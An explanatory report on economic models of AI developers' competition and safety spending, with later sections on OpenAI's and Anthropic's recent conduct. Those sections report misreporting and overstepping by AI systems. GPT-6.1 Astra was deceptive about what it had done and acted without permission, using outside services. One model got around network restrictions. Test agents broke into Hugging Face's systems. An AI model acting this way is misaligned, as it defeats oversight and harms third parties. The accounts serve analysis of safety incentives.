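The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study containing this warning in July 2026, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. American states have mostly regulated uses of AI, such as hiring, health care and insurance, while federal policy has concentrated on developers, according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*. The warning is relevant to these state laws because a rule that binds only a hospital or an insurer can backfire.

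Fewer standards would lower safety if buyers paid little for it, because the provider would do little safety work that it could withdraw. If each unit of safety earned 0.2 instead of 1, the product's safety would reach only 0.10 without a standard, and only standards between 0.075 and 0.10 would lower it.

### When buyers care only about performance

Buyers may not pay for safety at all. In *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024), customers choose the model that performs best, and developers care about safety only because a scandal would damage their reputation. An established developer faces stricter safety demands than a newcomer because it has more users, attracts more public attention and often must follow tighter rules.

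Each developer divides its training data between performance and safety. The safety data pulls the model away from the answers that would perform best, so an established developer falls short of the best possible performance even with unlimited data. A newcomer that faces no safety demands can match the established developer's performance with a limited amount of data.

The newcomer's data requirement grows more slowly as the established developer's dataset gets larger. If the established developer doubles a small dataset, the newcomer has to double its own. If it doubles a medium-sized dataset, the newcomer needs only about 68% more data, and if it doubles a large one, the newcomer needs hardly any more. These figures use a scaling exponent of 0.34, which Jagadeesan and colleagues take from research on language models.

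If the newcomer also faces safety demands, entry becomes harder as those demands approach the ones on the established developer. When the established developer has unlimited data, halving the difference between the two sets of demands multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8 at first, and by 15 or more once the difference is small.

Strict demands on leading developers alone should therefore bring in more competitors, while equal demands on everyone should keep them out. More competitors usually means lower token prices. But these newcomers succeed by putting less effort into safety, so customers who switch to them get less safe models. In Tsoy's model, this conflict doesn't arise because extra safety data never makes a model less useful.

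Which assumption about buyers is more accurate depends partly on whether they can recognise a safe product. Qian and colleagues argue that consumers find it hard to judge how often an AI product makes things up. They mention DoNotPay, which falsely advertised a "robot lawyer" able to replace human legal expertise. If such poor information halved what an accident costs an agency, the agency would want 29% less safety data in the example with β at 1.

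Qian and colleagues also model one provider and two competing firms that invest in the quality of their AI products. In their model, policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers, but policies that strengthen price competition do so only if computing or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices reduce what a firm earns from a better product, much as entry gives each travel agency less reason to invest in safety. None of these models includes an estimate of what business customers would pay for a safer AI model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

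### One provider and small accidents

Tsoy sketches a version with several providers. If switching between them is costly, competition lowers fees but leaves safety unchanged, because it improves only what each agency could get elsewhere. Threatening to use an open-weight model has the same effect. If agencies do use one that has had no extra safety training, they lose the provider's contribution, and in the example with eight agencies S would fall from 10.2 to 7.3.

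That version leaves out the race between developers to build more capable models, which might lead a developer to skimp on safety to beat its rivals even when its customers want safety.

The formulas are also approximations for identical agencies whose costs change only slightly when they adopt AI. If one agency could use AI to drive the others out of business, its investment would no longer vary smoothly, and it might either invest heavily to drive them out or invest nothing.

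Nobody has measured β for the accidents that agencies pay for. If β were 0.34, the exponent that Jagadeesan and colleagues use for language models, the two agencies with nearly identical products would use 56% more safety data than the joint-profit benchmark, rather than 35% more. But they would have only 14% fewer preventable accidents per booking, because each extra batch of data would prevent fewer of them.

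Tsoy's economic model covers frequent, limited errors and excludes catastrophes. A travel agency's incentive to pay for safety comes from the accident costs it bears itself, which can't exceed what it owns. It has almost no commercial reason to pay for an AI model that refuses to help build a weapon, because the victims would be other people and the agency wouldn't have to pay for the harm.

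## The equilibrium assumptions that decide the direction of a forecast

Most of the forecasts so far would change direction, or disappear, if one assumption were different.

| Model | Change | Forecast | What would reverse or cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligopoly price formula | More developers | Lower token prices | A newcomer that wins only buyers with simple work, so that the best model's price can rise |
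| Armstrong and colleagues | More teams | More danger | Teams that know only their own capability, which matters far more than cutting corners |
| Polborn | A third or later firm | Less danger if the prize is small | Danger that every firm adds to |
| Gan | More developers | More danger | A single cause of catastrophe shared by all developers, and a small prize |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More resources for each firm | Less danger in a small market | A market above the critical size |
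| Jensen and colleagues | Dearer computing power | Less danger if capable systems are much harder to make safe | Capable systems that are only slightly harder to make safe |
| Choi and colleagues | More similar models | Earlier release | Weak tests and a small first-mover advantage, so that firms wait to learn from a rival |
| Qi | A larger market share for the leader | Earlier first release | A lead that ends when the rival releases |
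| Tan | A worse shared catastrophe | No change in timing | A penalty that only the leader pays |
| Tsoy | More business customers | Less safety in total | A provider that already supplies all the safety data |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A higher risk of disaster | Firms hold back instead of racing | A disaster that leaves the firms' profits intact |

### Markets with several equilibria

The basic formula gives the direction of a change near one equilibrium, but a market can have several. Suppose hospitals buy AI only when the whole industry is fairly safe, so each of two developers wants to be safer when its rival is. Each chooses a safety level of 0.3 if its rival is below 0.4, and 0.8 if its rival is above 0.65. Between those levels, each raises its own safety by 0.02 for every 0.01 its rival adds. The market then has three equilibria, with both developers at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8.

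Now a court ruling makes each developer want 0.05 more safety whatever its rival does. The outer equilibria rise to 0.35 and 0.85, but the middle one falls to 0.45. Someone who applied the formula at the middle equilibrium would forecast that stricter liability makes AI less safe.

Samuelson's correspondence principle gives a reason to ignore the middle equilibrium, which is unstable. If one developer moves from 0.50 to 0.51, its rival moves to 0.52, the first then moves to 0.54, and they end up at 0.8. A small move down from 0.50 takes them to 0.3. Since a real market would not stay at 0.5 for long, an economist who observes a settled market can assume it is at a stable equilibrium, where the formula gives the right sign.

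The principle does not help to choose between 0.3 and 0.8. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that every game of strategic complements has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, provided each firm's own choices also reinforce each other. If a change makes each firm want to do more, neither of these two equilibria falls. But the market can still jump between them. If developers at 0.8 lose confidence in each other just as the ruling arrives, they could drop to 0.35, even though the ruling favours safety.

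A jump can also go the other way. If the ruling adds slightly more than 0.1 instead of 0.05, the lowest equilibrium disappears, and developers that started at 0.3 end up above 0.9. If the court later reverses the ruling, the developers fall back only to 0.8.

Milgrom and Chris Shannon extended the theory in 1994 to choices that do not vary smoothly, such as whether to release a model now. Their main condition, single crossing, requires that if a higher action is worth taking at one value of the parameter, it is also worth taking at every larger value. For example, if releasing early is worth it when the early firm keeps 60% of the later market, it must also be worth it at 70%. An economist can often check this condition without knowing the exact profits.

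These theorems require the firms' choices to be complements, and a change in one parameter can turn complements into substitutes. One example is the release game with a 30% chance that a model is unsafe, a liability of 3, a 60% share of the later market for the early firm, and tests that catch 70% of unsafe models. Here, greater similarity between the two models' risks reduces the number of early releases. Both firms release early if the risks are unrelated, but only one does if they are identical, because the other gains more by waiting to observe the first release.

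When two firms' choices are strategic substitutes, an economist can reverse the scale for one firm's choice and treat the game as one of complements. But the theorem then gives a direction only for changes that push the firms opposite ways, such as a subsidy to one and a tax on the other. If a change makes both firms want to do more, the theorem doesn't guarantee the direction of its effect on either one.

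### When a range is enough

A forecast can have a definite direction even if nobody knows which equilibrium the market will reach. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises with the level of the more advanced technology and disappears once both have stopped. The game can have many equilibria, but all of them lie between a lower and an upper bound.

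At the ceiling, the risk has grown to equal the proportional gain in profit from a little more technology for a firm whose rival is level with it. At the floor, the risk equals the same kind of gain for a firm whose rival has stayed at its starting level of technology. In one example, the most advanced technology ends up between 1.91 and 3.47, measured by how long a firm has worked on it.

Doubling the risk at every level of technology lowers this range to between 0.94 and 1.73. The whole new range is below the old one, so the firms must stop earlier, whichever equilibrium they were in. Raising the risk by only 20% gives a range of 1.64 to 3.01, which overlaps the old one. The bounds alone then don't rule out that firms go from stopping at 2.0 to stopping at 2.9, even though development has become more dangerous.

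*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a related model by Fudenberg and Koh in which firms can pause and resume, has the same limitation. In it, disaster can happen only when capabilities are ahead of safety research. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever capabilities are ahead, holding back becomes possible in equilibrium when that risk reaches 0.5, and racing stops being an equilibrium when it exceeds 1.

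Speeding up safety research to three quarters of the maximum speed of capabilities halves both thresholds. Racing then stops being an equilibrium at a risk of 0.6. At a risk of 0.4, holding back becomes possible, but firms that were already racing may continue.

### Paying once or paying until someone succeeds

Economists disagreed about how rivals affect research long before they applied their models to AI. Glenn Loury found in 1979 that more rivals lead each firm to put less effort into research, assuming that a firm pays for its research once, at the start. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed that one assumption, so that each firm pays every year until one of them succeeds, and found that more rivals lead each firm to put in more effort.

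A small example reproduces both results. Each of n developers chooses a speed h, its yearly chance of finishing if nobody has finished yet. The winner gets a prize worth 1, and developers discount the future at 10% a year. If H is the total speed of all the developers, the expected value of the prize to one developer is h/(0.1 + H).

If the developer pays h² once, its profit is

h/(0.1 + H) − h²

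Increasing speed slightly raises the expected prize at a rate of (0.1 + H − h)/(0.1 + H)² and the cost at a rate of 2h. With at least two developers, faster rivals reduce the gain from speeding up, because they will often finish first anyway, but leave the cost unchanged, so each developer slows down.

If it pays h² every year until the race ends, its profit is

(h − h²)/(0.1 + H)

The most profitable speed is now the one at which

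1 − 2h = (h − h²)/(0.1 + H)

The left-hand side is the extra yearly gain from going faster. The right-hand side is what the developer expects to earn from staying in the race, which it gives up sooner if it finishes sooner. Faster rivals reduce this value, so the developer has less reason to hold back. They also end the race earlier, so the developer pays for its higher speed for less time.

| Developers | Speed of each with one payment | Speed of each with yearly payments |
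|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Total speed rises with the number of developers in both columns, so the technology arrives earlier under either cost assumption. The assumption determines only whether each developer works faster or slower. This matters for safety when a developer has to take resources away from safety work to go faster.

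AI developers have both one-time and recurring costs. A four-year contract for chips resembles Loury's single payment, and renting chips by the month resembles Lee and Wilde's yearly payment. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers pay for computing power once, win or lose. But Lee and Wilde's result also requires that all firms stop spending once one succeeds. When one AI company releases a better model, its rivals usually keep spending, which removes part of the reason for each to speed up.

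### Who suffers from an accident

A worse catastrophe makes a firm more cautious only if holding back lowers its own expected loss. In Tan's model, increasing a loss that both sides share either leaves the timing unchanged or makes a side move sooner if it thinks its own system is safer.

Many harms fall on people outside the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread widely, comes late or is hard to trace. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping game, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If three quarters of disasters hurt only outsiders and left the firms in business, the ceiling in the earlier example would double from 3.47 to 6.93. The total risk of disaster at the new ceiling would be four times as high as at the old one.

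The harm can also depend on more than one competitor's safety work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states competing to build a dangerous technology, such as a powerful AI system. The paper compares a race in which only the winner's safety matters with races in which the loser's safety also matters, for example because both sides run risky tests.

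A state in this model values its rival's safe success at 1 minus the enmity between them. With enmity at 0.9, the rival's success is worth 0.1, so a state gains little from safety work that protects the world if the rival wins. If neither state knows how capable it is, giving the loser's safety the same weight as the winner's lowers each state's safety by 45% at that level of enmity, unless the states were already cautious enough to give up some speed without losing anything. With enmity at 0.5, each state's safety falls by 25%.

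### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes a race more dangerous. The clearest case is a race between two teams that each know exactly how capable the other is. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the other team overtake it by cutting corners.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 in capability and has a safety level of s. The other team can overtake it only by accepting a safety level of s − 0.1, which is also its chance of winning without a disaster. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. When e is 0.5, the two payoffs are equal at s = 0.2. The other team would overtake if s were any higher, so the leader chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

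If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety and strong ones are careful. If teams do not know their own capability either, they all choose the same safety level. The next table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when e is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum.

| Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
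|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |

When capabilities can differ widely, learning the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know each other's capabilities race dangerously if they are close together, whereas teams without this knowledge do so only if both are weak, which is less likely. When the maximum capability is below about 1.7, most teams are weak enough to cut corners anyway, and learning the rival's capability makes the race safer on average.

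Armstrong and colleagues assume that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect who wins, and find that learning how close the race is has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close together cut safety to win. The second effect is larger only when a small lead almost guarantees a win.

In the main comparison, public knowledge becomes the safer case when a parameter called decisiveness falls below 6. At 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning. Luck reduces the danger more when states know each other's capability, because most of the danger comes from close races, where luck means that cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. States that don't know where they stand react less to the same amount of luck.

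Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of information with the American missile programme. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Their example of the harm information can do is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose public launch in 1957 showed that the two countries were close and led President Eisenhower to speed up the American programme.

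Whether AI is a decisive race may change over time. When early estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists published important results openly. Once the path to a bomb became clearer, they stopped publishing and the project took more risks. If AI developers become similarly sure of what will work, publishing their progress could go from reducing danger to increasing it.

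Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that immediately see when a rival stops never go past the ceiling. If they find out too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall behind long before its rival noticed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay between building a model and releasing it has a similar effect, because it lets a firm build a larger secret lead.

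But faster news does not always help. In a version of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If news travels somewhat faster, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Both may then wait, which destroys an equilibrium in which they would have stopped immediately, although even faster news restores it.

### Firms that enter or leave

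Most of these models fix the number of firms, then change a parameter that would affect whether firms want to be in the market. In the race from the section on developer numbers, giving two firms ten times the resources lowers the risk of catastrophe from 22.1% to 20.4%. If the extra resources also attract a third firm, the risk rises to 25.0%, so the direction of the forecast depends on whether the number of firms is held fixed.

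Free entry can also create an effect that is absent when the number of firms is fixed. Suppose each developer in the oligopoly price formula has to pay 0.020 to be in the market. With a token cost of 0.2 and fairly similar models (g = 0.8), five developers can cover this cost, but six can't. A government then requires a safety test that costs each developer 0.010, however many tokens it sells.

If the number of developers is fixed, the token price stays at 0.35, because the test does not raise the cost of producing an extra token. If developers can leave, one of the five does, and the price rises to 0.38. Having fewer developers may also reduce the danger, although it may increase it in Polborn's version with a small prize. The test could therefore change the risk of catastrophe even if it never found a fault.

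It is reasonable to assume that the number of companies developing leading models stays fixed over a few months, because they need large data centres and experienced staff. This assumption works poorly for companies that host open-weight models, whose number more than tripled in about a year.

### Firms that copy instead of calculating

A Nash equilibrium assumes that each firm works out its best response and correctly expects what its rivals will do. Evolutionary models instead assume that firms imitate whatever has worked well for others. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, applied this approach to AI.

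In the simplest version of their race, firms meet in pairs and each is either careful or careless. A careless firm works 1.5 times as fast but loses everything if it has an accident. Two careful firms earn 0.5 each. Two careless firms each earn 0.75 times the chance of avoiding an accident. A careless firm that meets a careful one earns 1.5 times that chance, and the careful firm gets nothing.

| Chance of an accident | Better for both firms | Nash equilibrium | What spreads by imitation |
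|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both careless | Both careless | Carelessness |
| 33% to 67% | Both careful | Both careless | Carelessness |
| 67% to 78% | Both careful | Either | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Both careful | Either | Care |

At a 70% chance of an accident, two careful firms are in equilibrium, because a firm that became careless would earn 0.45 instead of 0.50. But if half the firms in the industry are careless, a careless firm earns 0.34 on average and a careful one 0.25, so firms copy the careless ones. Imitation therefore leads to the careless equilibrium, while the Nash approach allows both. A higher risk still leads to more care in both approaches, but the risk must be higher for care to spread through imitation.

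These calculations use average earnings, which firms can observe only if accidents are frequent. If a careless firm had a 1% chance of an accident each year, most careless firms would look successful for decades, and others would copy them even if an accident were ruinous. The assumption that firms imitate each other also works best for a large population, but only a few companies develop leading AI models, and each knows a lot about its own situation.

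In games of complements, it matters less whether firms calculate or imitate. Milgrom and Roberts also proved that firms that learn from their rivals' past choices end up between the lowest and highest equilibria under a wide range of learning rules. If there is only one equilibrium, firms reach it without having to predict each other correctly.

### Markets that are still moving

Even a correct equilibrium may be a poor guide if the market never gets close to it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), models how the gap between a leading and a following economy changes after artificial general intelligence arrives. The model can be used to compare how fast gaps close with how fast conditions change, although its resting point is not a Nash equilibrium because the two economies do not choose best responses.

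In the simplest case, x is the leader's advantage in technology and z is its advantage in putting AI to use. Each changes every year by

change in x = −0.2x + βz

change in z = −0.2z + ρx

The 0.2 means each gap would close by itself at a rate of 20% a year, as the follower copies and catches up. The parameter β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology widens its use. The gaps eventually halve every seven years if β and ρ are both 0.1, and double every seven years if both are 0.3. They shrink when βρ is below 0.04 and grow when it is above, because at 0.04 the two advantages reinforce each other as fast as the follower catches up.

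This example also shows how a forecaster can go wrong by looking only at the resting point. Suppose the leader has a lasting research advantage that adds 0.05 a year to x. With β and ρ at 0.1, x settles at 0.33. With both at 0.3, the leader moves further and further ahead, but the equations still have a resting point at −0.2, which would wrongly imply that better research puts the leader behind. The correspondence principle rules out this resting point for the same reason it rules out the safety level of 0.5 in the earlier example.

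Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen parameters, and the gaps closed in only 20% to 24% of them. That share depends on the ranges the parameters were drawn from, so it doesn't estimate how likely convergence is. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of the draws. A positive rate means that better AI speeds up its own improvement, which is enough to make the gap grow whatever the other parameters are. The rate was positive in 96% of the simulations in which the leader became 100 times richer than the follower.

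The speeds at which gaps close are more useful here. Sytsma bases the speed for AI use partly on the spread of smartphones, and the range of speeds would halve a gap in about two to eight years. Many of the conditions in models of AI competition change much faster. Rents for AI chips rose for most of 2026 and began to fall in November, and developers replace their best models within months.

Suppose an equilibrium has been rising steadily for a long time, and the market follows by closing a fixed share of the remaining gap each year, so it always lags behind. If the equilibrium then starts to fall at the same speed, the market keeps rising until the two meet. This takes exactly as long as the market needs to close half of any gap, which is its half-life. With a half-life of five years, the market would move in the opposite direction from the correct forecast for five years.

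Token prices can adjust much faster than that, at least for open-weight models. At the weekly rates Demirer and colleagues found on OpenRouter, half of open-weight prices would change within about six weeks if every price were equally likely to change. For closed models, this would take about a year and a half, though new model launches probably shorten the delay. No comparable figures exist for safety spending, so even a developer that is now cutting it may end up spending more than before.

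## What developers and experimental subjects have done

As part of its safety work, OpenAI uses automated monitors to check its most capable models for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. In August 2026, it reported that these monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the models they check, though the share varies widely between workloads (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

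A forecast of safety spending concerns a firm's whole budget and how it changes. At 20% of the monitored models' computing power, monitoring would take another 5% of OpenAI's total if those models use a quarter of it, and 1% if they use a twentieth. OpenAI did not publish the models' share alongside the 20%, or an earlier figure for comparison. The direction of change is clearer than the amount. OpenAI's monitoring used to concentrate on the workloads it considered riskiest, but the company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

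Developers' safety policies are poor evidence of how much they spend on safety. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counts nine developers whose policies include capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stricter safeguards apply. A developer could halve the staff who test for these thresholds without changing any of the thresholds in its policy.

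Staff numbers would be hard to interpret as well. OpenAI trains its models to be more honest about what they have done, which makes them both safer and easier to sell, so an engineer who works on this counts as both safety and product staff. Spending and safety can also move in opposite directions. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, more expensive computing power can reduce both the amount of safety work and the risk of disaster.

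Outsiders have to estimate testing time from announcement and release dates. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities and that it would expand testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in September (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026), so the extended testing before release lasted less than eight weeks. Outsiders can't tell from these dates how long OpenAI would have tested the model if it had fewer rivals.

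OpenAI has also disclosed that it paused training twice. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer. In late September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, after one of them got around the company's network restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Even if both pauses delayed the same release by their full length, it would come 25 days late. That is slightly less than the 30-day review considered earlier, so the delay alone would cost OpenAI little.

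### After a rival pulls ahead

In early December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google's new Gemini model had beaten OpenAI's on industry benchmarks, and Gemini's monthly users had risen from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, according to Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză?*. Altman moved staff to work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and postponed advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

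OpenAI hurried because it was falling behind, which makes sense only if customers keep moving to the better product and a company can regain a lost lead. The pre-emption game does not predict this reaction, because a follower in that game no longer hurries once it has lost the lead.

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues do better, because rivals in them can race harder when they know they are close together. But these models also predict less safety, and it is unclear from Mediafax's account of the memo whether that happened. The staff came from advertising and shopping. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can speed up only by taking resources from safety, whereas a company with many products can postpone some of them first. Under pressure from a rival, such a company might not cut safety spending until it has little else to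 cut.

Altman also told staff that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, so the model must have been almost finished when the memo went out. Showing that the code red shortened its testing would require knowing the release date OpenAI had planned before the code red.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* normally bars the company from releasing a highly capable model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment.

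This clause makes OpenAI's safety a strategic complement to its rivals' safety, but does not specify how strongly OpenAI would respond if a rival cut its own.

The clause permits a cut but does not require one. OpenAI tightened its requirements in August 2026 while Meta was accelerating, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. If OpenAI simply matched its rivals, it would have loosened its requirements. But Meta's acceleration may not have met the clause's condition, since a company can move faster without dropping its safeguards.

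Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 instead separates Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also commits to following the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

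Anthropic's reasoning resembles Polborn's model, in which the least careful firm determines the danger and extra caution by any other firm achieves nothing. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is weaker if every developer adds its own danger, because a pause by one still removes one possible source of a catastrophe. Anthropic also argues that a developer that stops loses its ability to do safety research, a reason that Polborn's model leaves out.

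The change also had causes other than competition. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement that its capability thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also says that one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards it had expected to need, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. A developer with no rivals would also have had ambiguous thresholds, and probably the same difficulty building safeguards alone.

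The timing also makes this case hard to use as a test. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. It was therefore responding to an expected change in its rivals' conduct, which outsiders can't date. By July it had revised the policy four more times, according to the version list in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

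A company can weaken a promise without spending less. Anthropic kept the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had activated in May 2025 and added a risk report every three to six months. The revision is good evidence of how Anthropic thinks about its rivals, but it shows little about how much safety work the company does.

When developers' safety efforts are complements, they can also rise together. Anthropic credits its original 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. Its new conditional commitments promise more safety if other developers provide more, whereas OpenAI's clause allows it to provide less if they do. Firms that follow such rules could settle at a high or a low level of safety, like the developers with stable equilibria at 0.3 and 0.8.

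In Choi and colleagues' release game, a promise to wait is enough in some cases but must be backed by a penalty in others. Neither company's policy shows which case applies to developers.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with less human help, in October 2026. It dropped the plan at the end of September because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intent, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside services when this could be unsafe.

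GPT-6.1 Astra became less "lazy" but overstepped the limits of its tasks more often, and the two changes seem to be connected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a tradeoff between keeping a model within the limits of its task and stopping it from giving up when the task gets difficult, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. This is direct evidence that a gain in performance can make a system less safe, as Jensen and colleagues assume when θ is positive. It does not show whether θ exceeds α/β, which determines the direction of their forecast for the price of computing power.

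The shelving fits the release game's equilibrium in which firms test first, and counts against the one in which they release before testing. It also fits Tsoy's model, since a business that lets an AI agent use its systems bears much of the harm when the agent oversteps.

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the news. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up only the improvement over a model a few weeks old. In the models of release timing, each firm has a single product, so they would overestimate this loss. On the other hand, OpenAI competes with Anthropic for software developers' business, and the news came a day before its annual conference for them.

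In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company's stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI has an interest in looking careful, but the shelved model makes the statement more credible. The statement supports the assumption that safety takes time, but it does not show that competition has little effect, because OpenAI might have introduced the same requirements earlier without rivals.

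In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in also undermines the release game's assumption that testing is harmless and the danger begins when customers get the model. Altman has since said that older safety frameworks focused on the release of finished models and that the industry must now pay more attention to development, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

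Harm during testing can change the forecast. In the release game with perfect tests, a liability of 3 and ρ at 0.5, a firm prefers to test if its rival does. Suppose that testing an unsafe model causes an accident, at a cost the firm would avoid by releasing immediately. If that cost exceeds about 0.07, or 7% of what a safe model earns alone in one period, the firm prefers to release without testing. Safer testing environments could therefore delay releases, even if the tests caught no more faults.

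### Why one decision fits several models

At least five changes could explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Each of them also implies something else that outsiders could look for.

| What may have changed | Model that fits | What else should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Tests showed that the model was probably unsafe | Choi and colleagues | Rivals with similar models find similar faults and hold back too |
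| Businesses became warier of agents that overstep | Tsoy | Customers pay more for models that stay within their limits |
| OpenAI expected to pay more for accidents | Choi and colleagues | Developers that courts and regulators can't reach do not slow down |
| Rivals seemed willing to slow down | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | OpenAI speeds up again if a rival does |
| OpenAI had just released another model | None of these models | Developers shelve fewer models when their current one is old |

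Several of these changes happened within weeks of each other. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and said that companies could not coordinate without an antitrust exemption. Altman replied that they could start without one, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that technology companies also faced new pressure to be accountable for misuse of their models, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. One shelved model is not enough evidence to tell these causes apart.

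OpenAI's later statements are also consistent with both explanations. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI said in December that its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and it called for common standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. A firm caught in a race to the bottom would want such standards, but so might a firm that feared its rivals were about to overtake it.

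### A change that affects only some developers

A better test needs a change that affects only some developers. Economists can then compare how much each group's behavior changed over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a new kind of cyberattack or a shift in public opinion. To study testing time this way, they would need both groups' testing times from before and after the change.

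Competition complicates the comparison because the unaffected firms react. In the first example, two firms choose how safe to be, and a is 0.6. Suppose that liability L rises from 2 to 3 for only one of them.

| How safety choices interact | Rise at the affected firm | Change at its rival | Difference | Rise if liability increases for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (c = 0.2) | 0.075 | +0.007 | 0.067 | 0.079 |
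| Substitutes (c = −0.2) | 0.122 | −0.012 | 0.134 | 0.114 |

The comparison gives the right direction for the effect of an industry-wide rule, but it understates the size when safety choices are complements and overstates it when they are substitutes. The sign of the rival's own change shows which of the two they are.

The US government's order against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 nearly created such a test. The order left Anthropic little choice, so its response reveals little about its incentives, but its rivals were free to react. If they had released models earlier to win Anthropic's customers, or tested for longer because competitive pressure had eased, that would have been evidence about how developers respond to each other.

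The comparison was soon confounded. Tech Brew reported that within about two weeks OpenAI was also limiting a release at the government's request and Meta was under pressure to submit its models for review. Both companies might have expected this from the day of the order and changed their plans. Open-weight models are exempt from the voluntary review framework, which allows another comparison, but developers of open and closed models differ in many other ways.

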